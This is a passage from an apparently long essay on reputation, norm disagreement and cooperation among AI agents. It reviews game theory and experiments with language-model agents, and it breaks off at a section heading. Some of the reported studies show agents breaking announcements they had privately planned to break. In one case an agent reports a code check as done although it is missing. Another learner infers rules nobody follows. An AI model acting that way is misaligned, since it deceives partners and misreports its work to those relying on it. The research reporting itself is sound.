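More information can make cooperation harder to sustain. If agents also see what the partner's opponents did, cooperation is possible only when the gain from defecting against a cooperator is less than half of what the victim loses. Above that limit, a defection is deterred only if it makes later partners defect at least half the time. Most agents seen defecting against a cooperator are then ordinary agents reacting to that opponent's bad record, so a partner that defected against a defector looks more likely to defect again than one that defected against a cooperator. The observer's best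 reply is to defect against the partner that defected against a defector, which removes the incentives that cooperation needs. The best record in Heller and Mohlin's analysis shows only how the partner treated opponents who cooperated. It supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma they consider, because agents can punish a defector without later partners holding it against them.

The base game's payoffs for a single period would fail both tests. A strike gains 4.3 against a peaceful agent and 3 against an attacker, and half of the victim's loss is only 1.85. (Strictly, the model doesn't cover these payoffs, because a strike raises the pair's joint payoff for the period from 2 to 2.6.)

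### How language models judge those who refuse

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 21 LLMs judged donors in short stories. Each model was told whether the donor had helped and what the model itself had previously thought of the recipient, and then marked the donor as good or bad. The 43,200 prompts varied the names, the wording and the type of help.

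All the models except Llama 2 7B agreed that helping a good agent is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of donors who helped bad recipients, but they differed over donors who refused to, which put these models somewhere between Scoring and Simple Standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule for bad recipients.

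Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents that all adopted the same model's judgements. Agents could help everyone, help nobody or help only those they thought good, and they tended to imitate whoever earned more. The percentages below are for public assessment, with a benefit of five times the cost and error rates of 1 percent.

| Norm | Donors who help (percent) | LLMs with similar judgements |
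|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 96 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple Standing | 75 | the newer versions in many families come close |
| Scoring | 51 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | 24 | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, in part |

Simple Standing probably does worse than Stern Judging here because it never penalises agents that help everyone. Such agents can become common, and agents that help nobody then exploit them, much as attackers exploited the pacifists in the base game.

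Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced the most cooperation when assessment was public but almost none when it was private, as the theory of Stern Judging predicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's produced a moderate amount in both cases, because observers who ignore the recipient's reputation can't disagree about it. Pires and colleagues conclude that only norms close to Scoring sustain moderate cooperation when opinions are private. This is less favourable to Simple Standing than Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result. However, the simulated agents could change how they acted but not how they judged, and none of the LLMs followed Simple Standing exactly.

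Developers may have trouble prompting a model to support cooperation. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models' judgements moved towards Scoring. Scoring is a reasonable choice if opinions are private, but a poor one if all agents share a public record.

Nearly all models also judged somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background suggested by the names in the story, though the type of help mattered more. Two agents running on the same model could therefore disagree about a refusal because they read different descriptions of it. Agents running on different models may disagree even when they have the same description and the same opinion of the recipient. Llama 3.3 70B would usually approve of an agent that refuses to help a wrongdoer, while Claude 3.5 Haiku would usually condemn it. The simulations leave out disagreement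 between models because each population used only one model's norm.

### Records of strangers in CoopEval

A model's opinion of a story doesn't show how it would act with something at stake. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents in four games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points.

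Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of mechanism for supporting cooperation against a baseline with none. Under repetition, agents kept the same partners. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw what its current partner had done in up to three recent rounds. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, their partners and so on. The other mechanisms were mediators, to which agents could hand over their decisions, and contracts, which attached payments to actions. The table shows payoffs averaged over the games and models, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

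| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None, single round | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. All the mechanisms could in theory support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them. Reputation recovered only about half as much as repetition. Tewolde and colleagues note that in the most comparable experiment with people, participants gave more when reciprocity was indirect than when it was direct.

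All six models earned less with the fuller record, even though it should have helped agents tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The differences are small compared with the variation between games, so the safest conclusion is that the extra information didn't help. The models also tended to cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma when shown fewer past rounds, which suggests that they handled long histories poorly.

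The theory of private assessment explains little of this failure. CoopEval's records were accurate, so no agent could misread an act, and much of the defection began before the agents had any record to disagree about. In the first round under reputation, the models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100 percent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

The models also failed to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. None of the norms described above would recommend this, and it greatly weakens the incentive to build a good record. The models' explanations suggest distrust. In the reputation condition, 58 percent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended or would do, and reciprocity did not appear as a reason. So one of the five premises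 behind restraint did not hold, because these agents did not expect the others to respond as the norm requires.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1, a partner's cooperation raised it by 2, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.8. If partners look only at the last round, cooperating is worthwhile when it raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by at least 62.5 percentage points. If they respond equally to all three rounds on display, an increase of 26 points for each round of cooperation is enough. Partners that treat cooperators no better than newcomers may well respond too weakly to meet these thresholds, in which case it is sensible to defect against them.

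Part of the failure resembles what theory predicts for first-order rules. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time when their partner had defected in the last round, even though some of those partners had probably been responding to a defector. An agent that punished a defector could therefore become a target itself.

Heller and Mohlin's analysis gives another reason to expect cooperation to be difficult in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does, and a cooperative partner loses 2, so the game lies exactly on the boundary of both their conditions for cooperation. GPT-4o, which sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable", also resembles the agents with fixed strategies that make cooperation fragile in their model. A game with more to gain from cooperation would be a fairer test of reputation.

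### Gossip

Agents can bring their opinions closer together by talking about one another. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) models gossip as a series of rounds in which a randomly chosen agent adopts another's opinions. After k rounds among Z agents, disagreement falls to e^(−k/Z) of its original level. With 100 agents, that is 37 percent after 100 rounds and 5 percent after 300. Because agents copy opinions whether or not they are accurate, a false accusation can spread in the same way.

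Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip among LLM agents told to pursue their own interests. In their donation game, no two agents meet twice, and only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. Zhu and colleagues prove that defection is then the only equilibrium, even if the game never ends. Kandori's contagion doesn't apply because it needs a finite group, and an endless game without repeated meetings needs an infinite one. If recipients can tell everyone what donors did, cooperation becomes an equilibrium as long as the discount factor is at least c/b, but universal defection remains one too.

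Four of the models Zhu and colleagues tested were chat models without special training in reasoning. In the endless game without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8 percent of the time, and GPT-4o Mini helped 36 percent of the time. The researchers then let witnesses broadcast messages to the whole group in any of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. They report that gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight models, and that the agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. Models trained for reasoning cooperated when a good reputation would benefit them and otherwise held back, while chat models often helped even when it was not in their interest.

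These results look better than CoopEval's, but gossip was not the only difference between the experiments. Zhu and colleagues' agents also reviewed their past decisions after each round and, in some versions, received an explanation of the game's equilibria. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages, so the witnesses' explanations of their judgements may have mattered as well as their reports of what had happened.

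Every message in the experiment went to the whole group, so the experiment doesn't show that LLM agents can cope with private opinions. Agents that hear gossip only from their neighbours could still split into camps. Even a truthful message that everyone receives can lead to disagreement if listeners judge by different norms. For example, a report that A refused to help a known wrongdoer would lower A's reputation under Scoring but raise it under Stern Judging.

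## Not knowing which rule is in force

Two agents with different norms can go to war even though each believes it has kept the peace.

Suppose A and B share a computing cluster on which each has reserved time, and B often leaves some of its time idle. A's rule lets anyone use idle time, but under B's rule reserved time belongs to its holder even when idle, so using it counts as harm. Using B's idle time adds 0.2 per period to A's payoff and lowers B's by 0.1, because B's jobs sometimes have to wait. Otherwise the payoffs are the same as in the base game, and both agents play the grim trigger.

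1. A uses B's idle time. By its own rule, it is being peaceful.
2. B sees a violation. It assumes that A has started a war, in which case attacking is its best reply, so it deletes A's files. To B, this is justified punishment.
3. A sees an unprovoked attack by an agent it never harmed, and it retaliates.
4. B sees an offender striking back at the agent that punished it. Both now attack in every period.

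A gets 1.2 in total and B gets 8.1. If both had followed A's rule, A would have got 12 and B 9. If both had followed B's rule, each would have got 10. So both agents would have done better by following the same rule, whichever of the two it was.

B noticed the act, knew who did it and was willing to respond, so better monitoring or attribution would only have started the war sooner. A milder strategy doesn't help much either. If each agent answers harm with a single strike and then returns to peace, A still keeps using idle time because its rule allows it, so B strikes and A strikes back in every period. Bystanders widen the conflict, since those that share A's rule will punish B and those that share B's will punish A.

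A can protect itself if it suspects that B's rule is different. A gets 10 if it leaves the idle time alone. If it uses the time, it gets 12 if B tolerates this and 1.2 if B goes to war. A should therefore leave the time alone if it thinks there is more than about a 19 percent chance that B's rule forbids using it. But an agent that follows every rule it thinks another might hold will give up a great deal, and others may invent strict rules to exploit it.

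### When only the size of the response is in dispute

Now suppose both agents agree that using idle time is an offence, but B's rule permits a response one and a half times as large as the harm, while A's permits only an equal one. This disagreement is much less dangerous, because it doesn't matter until someone breaks the rule or seems to. In the first example, the war began while both agents were obeying their own rules.

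If A does commit an offence, say a harm of 1 unit, B responds with 1.5. A accepts 1 unit as deserved and regards the other 0.5 as a new offence. If A answers with 0.5, B thinks A is resisting a lawful punishment and responds with 0.75. A regards all of that as unjustified, because it believes it was only punishing B's excess. From then on, each agent sees everything the other does as an offence, as in the first example, and B's responses also grow by half each time.

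A can stop this by not responding to the first excess, which means accepting 0.5 units of harm once. In the first example, A would have to accept B's whole response, and would face it again in every period unless A stopped using idle time.

Designers may find such differences more easily if they write down the offence and the punishment separately. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, propose an agent programming language that separates the two. In their example, one statement obliges an agent to finish a task within three seconds, and another fines the agent if it fails, unless it is in an emergency. Two agents could agree on the first statement but not the second, or agree on both but disagree about what counts as an emergency.

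### Ignorance and disagreement

The war over idle time could have two causes. A may not know a rule that everyone else on the cluster follows. Learning the rule would then solve the problem, because A would rather give up the idle time than fight. Or A may know B's rule and think its own is better. Either rule could keep the peace if both agents followed it, since even under A's rule B gets 9, compared with about 8 if it strikes first. But A prefers the rule that gives it 12, and B prefers the one that gives it 10.

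Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues study the second case in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They call a game a bargaining problem if it has several efficient equilibria and the players prefer different ones. An equilibrium is efficient if no other outcome would benefit one player without hurting the other.

In the simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. A player that wants the highest total will choose Bach, and one that cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky. One that wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs will prefer that a single coin toss decide for both, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5. All three principles are impartial, in that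 none favours a player for being who it is.

These principles also support different rules on idle time. A's rule gives a higher total, 21 rather than 20, while B's rule gives the worse-off agent 10 rather than 9. Each owner can therefore defend the rule that suits its own agent.

Symmetric games are easier. If one concert gave the two players payoffs of 3 and 2, and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial principle would recommend a fair coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some demands. If one outcome gives the players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial principle supports the latter, even though the second player would do slightly better under it.

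### Training agents on different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built agents without consulting each other. One training method first teaches an agent to cooperate in the way that maximises a chosen measure of welfare. The agent also learns to punish its partner when the partner seems to defect. The other method was Foerster and colleagues' early form of opponent shaping.

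In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In bargaining problems, they did somewhat worse if they had learned the same idea of fairness, and usually much worse if they had learned different ones.

One of the bargaining problems closely resembles the dispute over idle time. Two agents move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Some coins are shared: the agents can collect them only by stepping on them together, and they benefit one agent more than the other. Only the agent of the same colour can collect the other kind. Collecting only shared coins gives the highest total. By the standard of an agent that dislikes inequality, the agent that gains less should sometimes take a coin of its own, but an agent trained to maximise the total may treat this as defection and punish it.

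Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best outcome under one of the two ideas of fairness. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. When an agent that disliked inequality replaced one of them, the score fell to 0.12. When the replacement was willing to follow either idea, the score was 0.69.

The willing agent first checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another idea of fairness on a list it has been given. If it does, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits nothing on the list. In the repeated concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common.

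But a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because if its partner accepts only one idea of fairness, the pair ends up following that one. So each owner may prefer to build an agent that insists on its own rule. The table shows the totals for A and B, in that order, in the dispute over idle time. The totals hold if a flexible agent recognises the other's rule before any strike, and two flexible agents are equally likely to end up with either rule.

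| | B insists on its rule | B accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on its rule | 1.2 and 8.1 | 12 and 9 |
| A accepts either rule | 10 and 10 | 11 and 9.5 |

The owners are playing a game of chicken, in which each does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists. A's owner should choose a flexible agent if it thinks there is more than about a 10 percent chance that B will insist. The threshold for B's owner is higher, at about 36 percent, because B strikes first in the war and so loses less from it.

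Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. If two agents follow different equilibria, neither can get more than it would in whichever of the two is worse for it. Otherwise it could gain by departing from that equilibrium, and no agent can gain by departing from an equilibrium alone. To do better against partners with other rules, an agent must give up playing an equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

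Agents that make no allowance for other rules can do far worse. Stastny and colleagues prove, for a class of repeated games, that two agents using threats to enforce different ideas of fairness can end up punishing each other. Each sees a departure from its own plan and responds by holding down the other's payoff, which is the same kind of threat that the folk theorem uses to support cooperation. Eventually neither gets more than the worst payoff the other can force on it, which in the base game is the payoff of permanent war.

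### Agreeing in advance

Choosing among several workable rules is an example of the *equilibrium selection problem* in game theory. Agents can also end up fighting because they start from different probabilities, which is the *prior selection problem*. Suppose B's owner expects A to think there is a 50 percent chance that B will fight over idle time. Because that is well above A's cutoff of 19 percent, B's owner builds an agent that will fight, confident that it will never have to. But A starts from a probability of 10 percent, so it uses the idle time and B fights.

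If both sides had used 50 percent, A would have held back. If both had used 10 percent, B's owner would have known that the threat wouldn't work and could have built a more tolerant agent. Neither figure is obviously unreasonable for agents that have never met, and the harm comes from the two sides using different ones.

Owners could agree, before they deploy their agents, on one idea of fairness, how their agents will punish departures from it, and how to calculate probabilities from evidence that both agents can see. If they can't agree on all of this, they might at least settle the procedure their agents will use in the most dangerous disputes. The owners will still want different rules, but they can argue about them before anyone has done any harm.

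This reply is convincing for two companies that know their agents will meet. It is less convincing for an agent that meets unfamiliar agents, because their owners may never have spoken to each other. Full coordination is also in tension with having two agents at all, because owners that could agree on everything could often deploy just one.

Agents may also have reasons to misreport what they believe. If A and B agreed to average their stated probabilities that B will fight, A would state a lower probability than it believes to make B's threat look weaker. The same problem arises with payoffs. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic because it is hard to get anyone to disclose their preferences honestly.

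### Harmless rules and the strength of enforcement

When a rule is settled, an agent that doesn't know it can learn it by watching others. The agent also has to learn whether others enforce the rule, because an unenforced rule deters nobody. In Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's framework, a group can keep order without a central authority if its members agree on which acts are punishable and enough of them are willing to punish.

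*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses this framework to explain why groups enforce rules that seem pointless. It calls a rule *silly* if breaking it doesn't directly affect anyone else's welfare. The main example comes from a study of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows, keep them warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. The one man who made very long arrows with bright feathers was mocked and didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

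Such rules give members more chances to see whether others will punish violations. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, each interaction involves an outsider who may break a rule and two group members, a potential victim and a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and signaling this slightly reduces their payoff in each interaction. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't. When the rule is silly, the outsider's choice doesn't affect the victim's payoff.

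Everyone knows the rules but not what share of members are punishers. Ignoring the small signalling payments, belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members update their estimates of this share after each interaction and can leave permanently.

The simulations started with groups of 100, 60 percent of whom were punishers. When members were already fairly sure of this percentage, silly rules only added to their losses from signalling. When the loss was 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed.

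Silly rules helped when members had become less certain how many of them were punishers. They still estimated the share of punishers at 60 percent, but with so little evidence that meeting one non-punisher lowered the estimate to 40 percent. Some then left a group that was worth staying in. If nine interactions in ten concerned silly rules, members saw about ten bystanders for every important interaction, so they could correct a false impression before it did much damage. With a small enough signalling payment, about 75 percent of these groups still existed after 250 important interactions per member, with about 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised.

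Silly rules also helped members leave a group that no longer protected them. When only 40 percent were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was better for their members.

AI agents could learn whether others enforce their norms by watching how they respond to violations that do little harm. But this signal is useful only if the same agents enforce both silly and serious rules. In the model, a punisher punishes every violation. If real agents retaliated only against serious violations, a newcomer could see many silly ones go unpunished and wrongly conclude that it could attack safely.

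### Learning to punish and to obey

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agents already knew how to recognise and punish violations. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested whether silly rules also help agents that have to learn both skills from scratch. They trained groups of 12 agents, 8 of which played in each episode. The agents moved around a grid collecting berries, which came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry.

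Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no rule. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and when an agent ate one, the other agents saw it change colour. In the third, eating a certain harmless berry was also taboo. Any agent could fire a beam at another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

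Agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because the damage came too long after eating them. Agents with a taboo learned to punish offenders before they learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents with two taboos broke them more often at first but less often later, and spent less time poisoned throughout.

The additional taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of training, because the agents lost points by enforcing a useless rule. The second taboo also seemed to make punishment more accurate. Some groups with one taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but groups with two taboos did not.

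The agents in this experiment couldn't disagree about what happened or what the rule was, because the environment marked offenders in a colour that all the others could see and rewarded agents for punishing correctly. The experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a classification they already share, but not how they come to share one.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, remove part of this help. A *sanction* here is an act that expresses a group's disapproval, such as a punishment. Every agent sees all the sanctions but learns separately. One component of each agent learns to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and the agent has a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Vinitsky and colleagues report that norms emerge among such agents and examine when those norms benefit the group.

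Agents that see the same sanctions may still learn different rules if they can't tell a punishment from an offence. On the computing cluster, everyone might see B strike A and then A strike B. One observer might take B's strike for a punishment and learn that using idle time is wrong. Another might take it for an unprovoked attack, see A's reply as the punishment, and learn that B was wrong to strike.

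### Inferring a rule from what others avoid

Agents can also learn rules when nobody breaks them. If B and its neighbours keep passing up idle time they could use, A has reason to suspect a rule. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) builds agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that the others follow one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It compares what they do with what they would probably do if a given norm were in force, and updates the norm's probability by Bayes' rule.

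For instance, suppose an agent with no rule against using idle time uses it in 80 percent of cases, and an agent with such a rule uses it in 5 percent. If A initially gives the rule a probability of 5 percent, seeing another agent pass up idle time once raises that to 20 percent. After four such observations, it is 96 percent. If A then sees an agent use idle time, the probability falls to 63 percent.

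Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested one learner among three experienced agents in a world with apple trees, a river that needed cleaning and marked territories. The experienced agents followed five norms, and the learner considered 68 possible ones. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions. It had the most trouble with a duty to give the cleaner apples in return. The agent that owed the apples often couldn't catch the cleaner in time, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

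The learner also came to believe in many norms that nobody followed. By the end it had found an average of 83 percent of the real norms, but only about a third of the norms it was confident of were real. Some of the false ones described situations that never arose. For example, the others kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move around when it was very dirty and concluded that doing so was forbidden.

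An agent that believes in too many rules is merely overcautious if it applies them only to itself, but it becomes dangerous if it also punishes others, because it will attack agents that have broken no actual rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments avoid this problem because the agents never punish one another. They obey the norms they believe in because their designers gave them an internal penalty for violations.

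Another experiment tested whether norms survive when newcomers replace older agents. Newcomers picked up a ban on taking too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But duties, such as cleaning the river, disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each duty applied only to certain agents at certain times, so newcomers seldom saw anyone carry it out. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

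This result is worrying where restraint depends on the threat of retaliation. Agents can see others obey the rule against striking in every period, but the duty to punish attackers rarely arises while the peace lasts. Newcomers might therefore learn to be peaceful without learning to retaliate, which would leave them open to the first attacker.

Three learners that started without any norms also came to share some, although many were silly. This worked because each assumed that there were shared norms to find, and none had a strong reason to prefer its own. That assumption misleads a newcomer when the other agents disagree. If it sees A use idle time and B leave it alone, the newcomer may conclude that there is no rule, and B will then punish it for using idle time.

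### Language models joining a group

LLM agents can form a convention without central direction. In experiments that Ashery and colleagues reported in 2025, LLM agents met in pairs and did better when they chose the same name for something. The populations settled on a shared name, but a large enough minority that stuck to another name could make the rest switch. The agents had little to lose by changing names, however, so they faced an easier problem than A and B do.

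Joining a group that already has a norm seems harder. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a group of LLM agents that discussed difficult exam questions. Two established agents followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the established agents answered only "No response." If it complied, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer more accurately. The norms were arbitrary so that the newcomer could not know them from training.

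Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norms, even when they ran on a leading model. They did much better when Wynn and colleagues added a separate component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. Performance still varied considerably with the type of norm and the model.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that the group didn't enforce. The newcomers copied these too. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's written description of the norm also listed another symbol and two words that were only habits. Agents that followed the real norm better also tended to copy more of the irrelevant habits. Components that tracked what the group punished reduced the copying but didn't end it.

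Newcomers did not become more selective about what they copied when copying habits left less room for their answers. In a further test, the newcomer had to keep its answers under 200 words, while some established agents had habits such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that could tell habits from norms would have dropped the sonnet, but most newcomers did much worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. Both measures fell by more than half for the model that had previously done best. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which young children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

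Norms about serious harm may be easier for LLM agents to recognise, because their training data contains a great deal about theft and sabotage. But they can't learn from training whether idle time on a particular cluster is free for anyone to use. A newcomer that copied all its neighbours' habits would leave the idle time alone if they did, but it would become a threat to others if it mistook those habits for norms and started to enforce them.

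## What can stand in for common knowledge

A newcomer would do better if somebody told it the rules than if it had to guess them from its neighbours' habits. Agents could also announce their plans, post rules where everyone can see them, let others inspect their strategies, or let a third party act for them. Each of these methods supplies part of the knowledge agents need to show restraint, but assumes they already share some other knowledge.

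### Talking before acting

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that cheap talk can prevent an arms race. Economists use *cheap talk* to mean messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. It can work even though a promise of peace seems to carry no information, since an agent in the base game wants the other to be peaceful whether or not it plans to be peaceful itself.

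In their model, two agents decide at the same moment whether to build weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Suppose each agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, an unarmed agent loses 12 if the other is armed, and an agent gains about 0.018 from being the only one armed. Only an agent with a cost below 0.018 would build no matter what the other did, and the chance of facing such an agent is 0.18 percent.

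Without messages, both agents always build weapons. Suppose an agent whose cost of building is c expects only agents with lower costs to build. It meets one of those with probability c/10, so its expected loss from staying unarmed is 1.2c, which is more than the cost of building. This is true for every c, so there is no cost above which agents stay unarmed.

Suppose each agent first says "Hawk" or "Dove". In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, agents with costs between 0.8 and 1 say Hawk and all others say Dove. If both say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, only agents with costs below 0.8 build. Both agents now stay unarmed 81 percent of the time.

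The agents most eager to arm say Dove because they hope to catch the other unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it. Agents with costs between 0.8 and 1 mostly want to match what the other does, so they say Hawk to find out what that will be. Because these agents don't say Dove, the fear doesn't spread. After both agents say Dove, one with a cost just above 1 sees an 8.2 percent chance that the other will build. Its expected loss from staying unarmed is about 0.98, which is less than its cost of building, so it can stay unarmed.

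These messages supply knowledge about payoffs and plans, but the agents must already know how likely each cost is and how the other uses the two words. Even then, both agents ignoring the messages is also an equilibrium. Talk can't help if striking first is so profitable that an agent would do it even to a peaceful opponent, or if the danger comes from false alarms rather than doubts about the other's motives.

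LLM agents often use the same words differently. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then privately chose its action. The experiment covered 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 runs of each. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in some of the games when all five ran on the same model.

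| Model | A game with few broken | A game with many broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 (Weakest Link) | 96.7 (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (Weakest Link) | 61.9 (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2 (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6 (El Farol Bar) |

In the games where agents deviated from their announcements most often, they had already written the deviation in their private plans in more than 90 percent of cases. But a broken announcement isn't always harmful. In the Diner's Dilemma, agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning an average of 2.99 out of the 3 that full cooperation brings. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but earned 2, the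 payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

Honesty didn't guarantee restraint either. When GPT-5.2 and Claude agents played together, they soon learned to say truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2.

A single Llama agent grouped with four agents of another model earned much less than they did. It earned 0.82 per round against 2.37 for GPT-5.2 agents, and 0.02 against 2.62 for Claude agents. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one whatever it announced. The gap lasted all ten rounds. It was wider when the Llama agent announced last, so hearing the others' announcements first only misled it more.

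These agents had something to gain by breaking their word. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed that motive, and promises still failed. Each of their 652 tasks gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features.

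Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Messages reduced conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicting edits in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 51.5 percent for other pairs. But agents that had agreed on who would edit which lines could still build parts that didn't work together.

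Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures by hand. They attributed 42 percent to agents that ignored what their partner had told them, 32 percent to broken commitments and 26 percent to poor communication. In one case an agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it. The partner couldn't have noticed because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But a broken promise between agents like these is weak evidence of hostility, and an agent that retaliated against every one would often be punishing incompetence.

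### Public rules and public rulings

The difference between announcing a rule publicly and telling each agent privately grows with the size of the group. The registry described earlier, which sends each agent a separate notice and loses one in a hundred, is good enough for two agents in the base game. But suppose the group is larger and a single attack starts a general war. An agent that has received its notice will then keep the peace only if it is at least 60 percent sure that all the others have received theirs. In a group of 51, the probability is just above 60 percent. In a group of 100, it is only 37 percent, so the agent attacks, even though about 99 of the 100 agents know the norm.

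A public announcement fails for every agent at once, so an agent that sees it knows that the others do too. A computing cluster could come close to this by refusing access to any agent that hasn't loaded the current rules. An agent that met another on the cluster would then know that the other had received them.

Having the same rules would not prove that both agents understood them in the same way. The rule "Do not interfere with another agent's reserved time" does not specify whether using reserved but idle time counts as interference. A and B went to war over that question, and they need someone to decide it.

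Both agents could accept a body that publicly rules on such cases. The body only has to announce, where everyone can see it, which strikes are offences and which are justified punishment. It doesn't have to find the better rule, since either one leaves both agents better off than the war, and it doesn't need any force of its own. Its rulings also give the agents a shared opinion of each agent's standing, which allows a strict norm such as Stern Judging to work.

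The agents must already agree on which body has final authority over the rules. If agent A follows one registry and agent B follows another, they still lack common knowledge of the rules.

The agents also suffer from the body's mistakes. Suppose the body catches every real strike in the base game but sometimes announces one that never happened, and each announcement starts a permanent war. Restraint is then worthwhile only if false announcements occur in at most about 4.4 percent of periods. A public error turns the whole group against an innocent agent, whereas an error by one agent judging privately puts that agent at odds with the rest.

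Capture is worse, because the errors then all favour one side. A body that answers to A could condemn B whenever B fights back and never condemn A's strikes. B would go along with this as long as obeying is better for it than permanent war. If both are very patient, A can strike in every sixth period, like the extortioner described earlier, and more often if bystanders help to punish B for resisting. An authority that settles who the offender is will also be the most valuable target on the network for bribery or hacking.

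### Strategies that others can read
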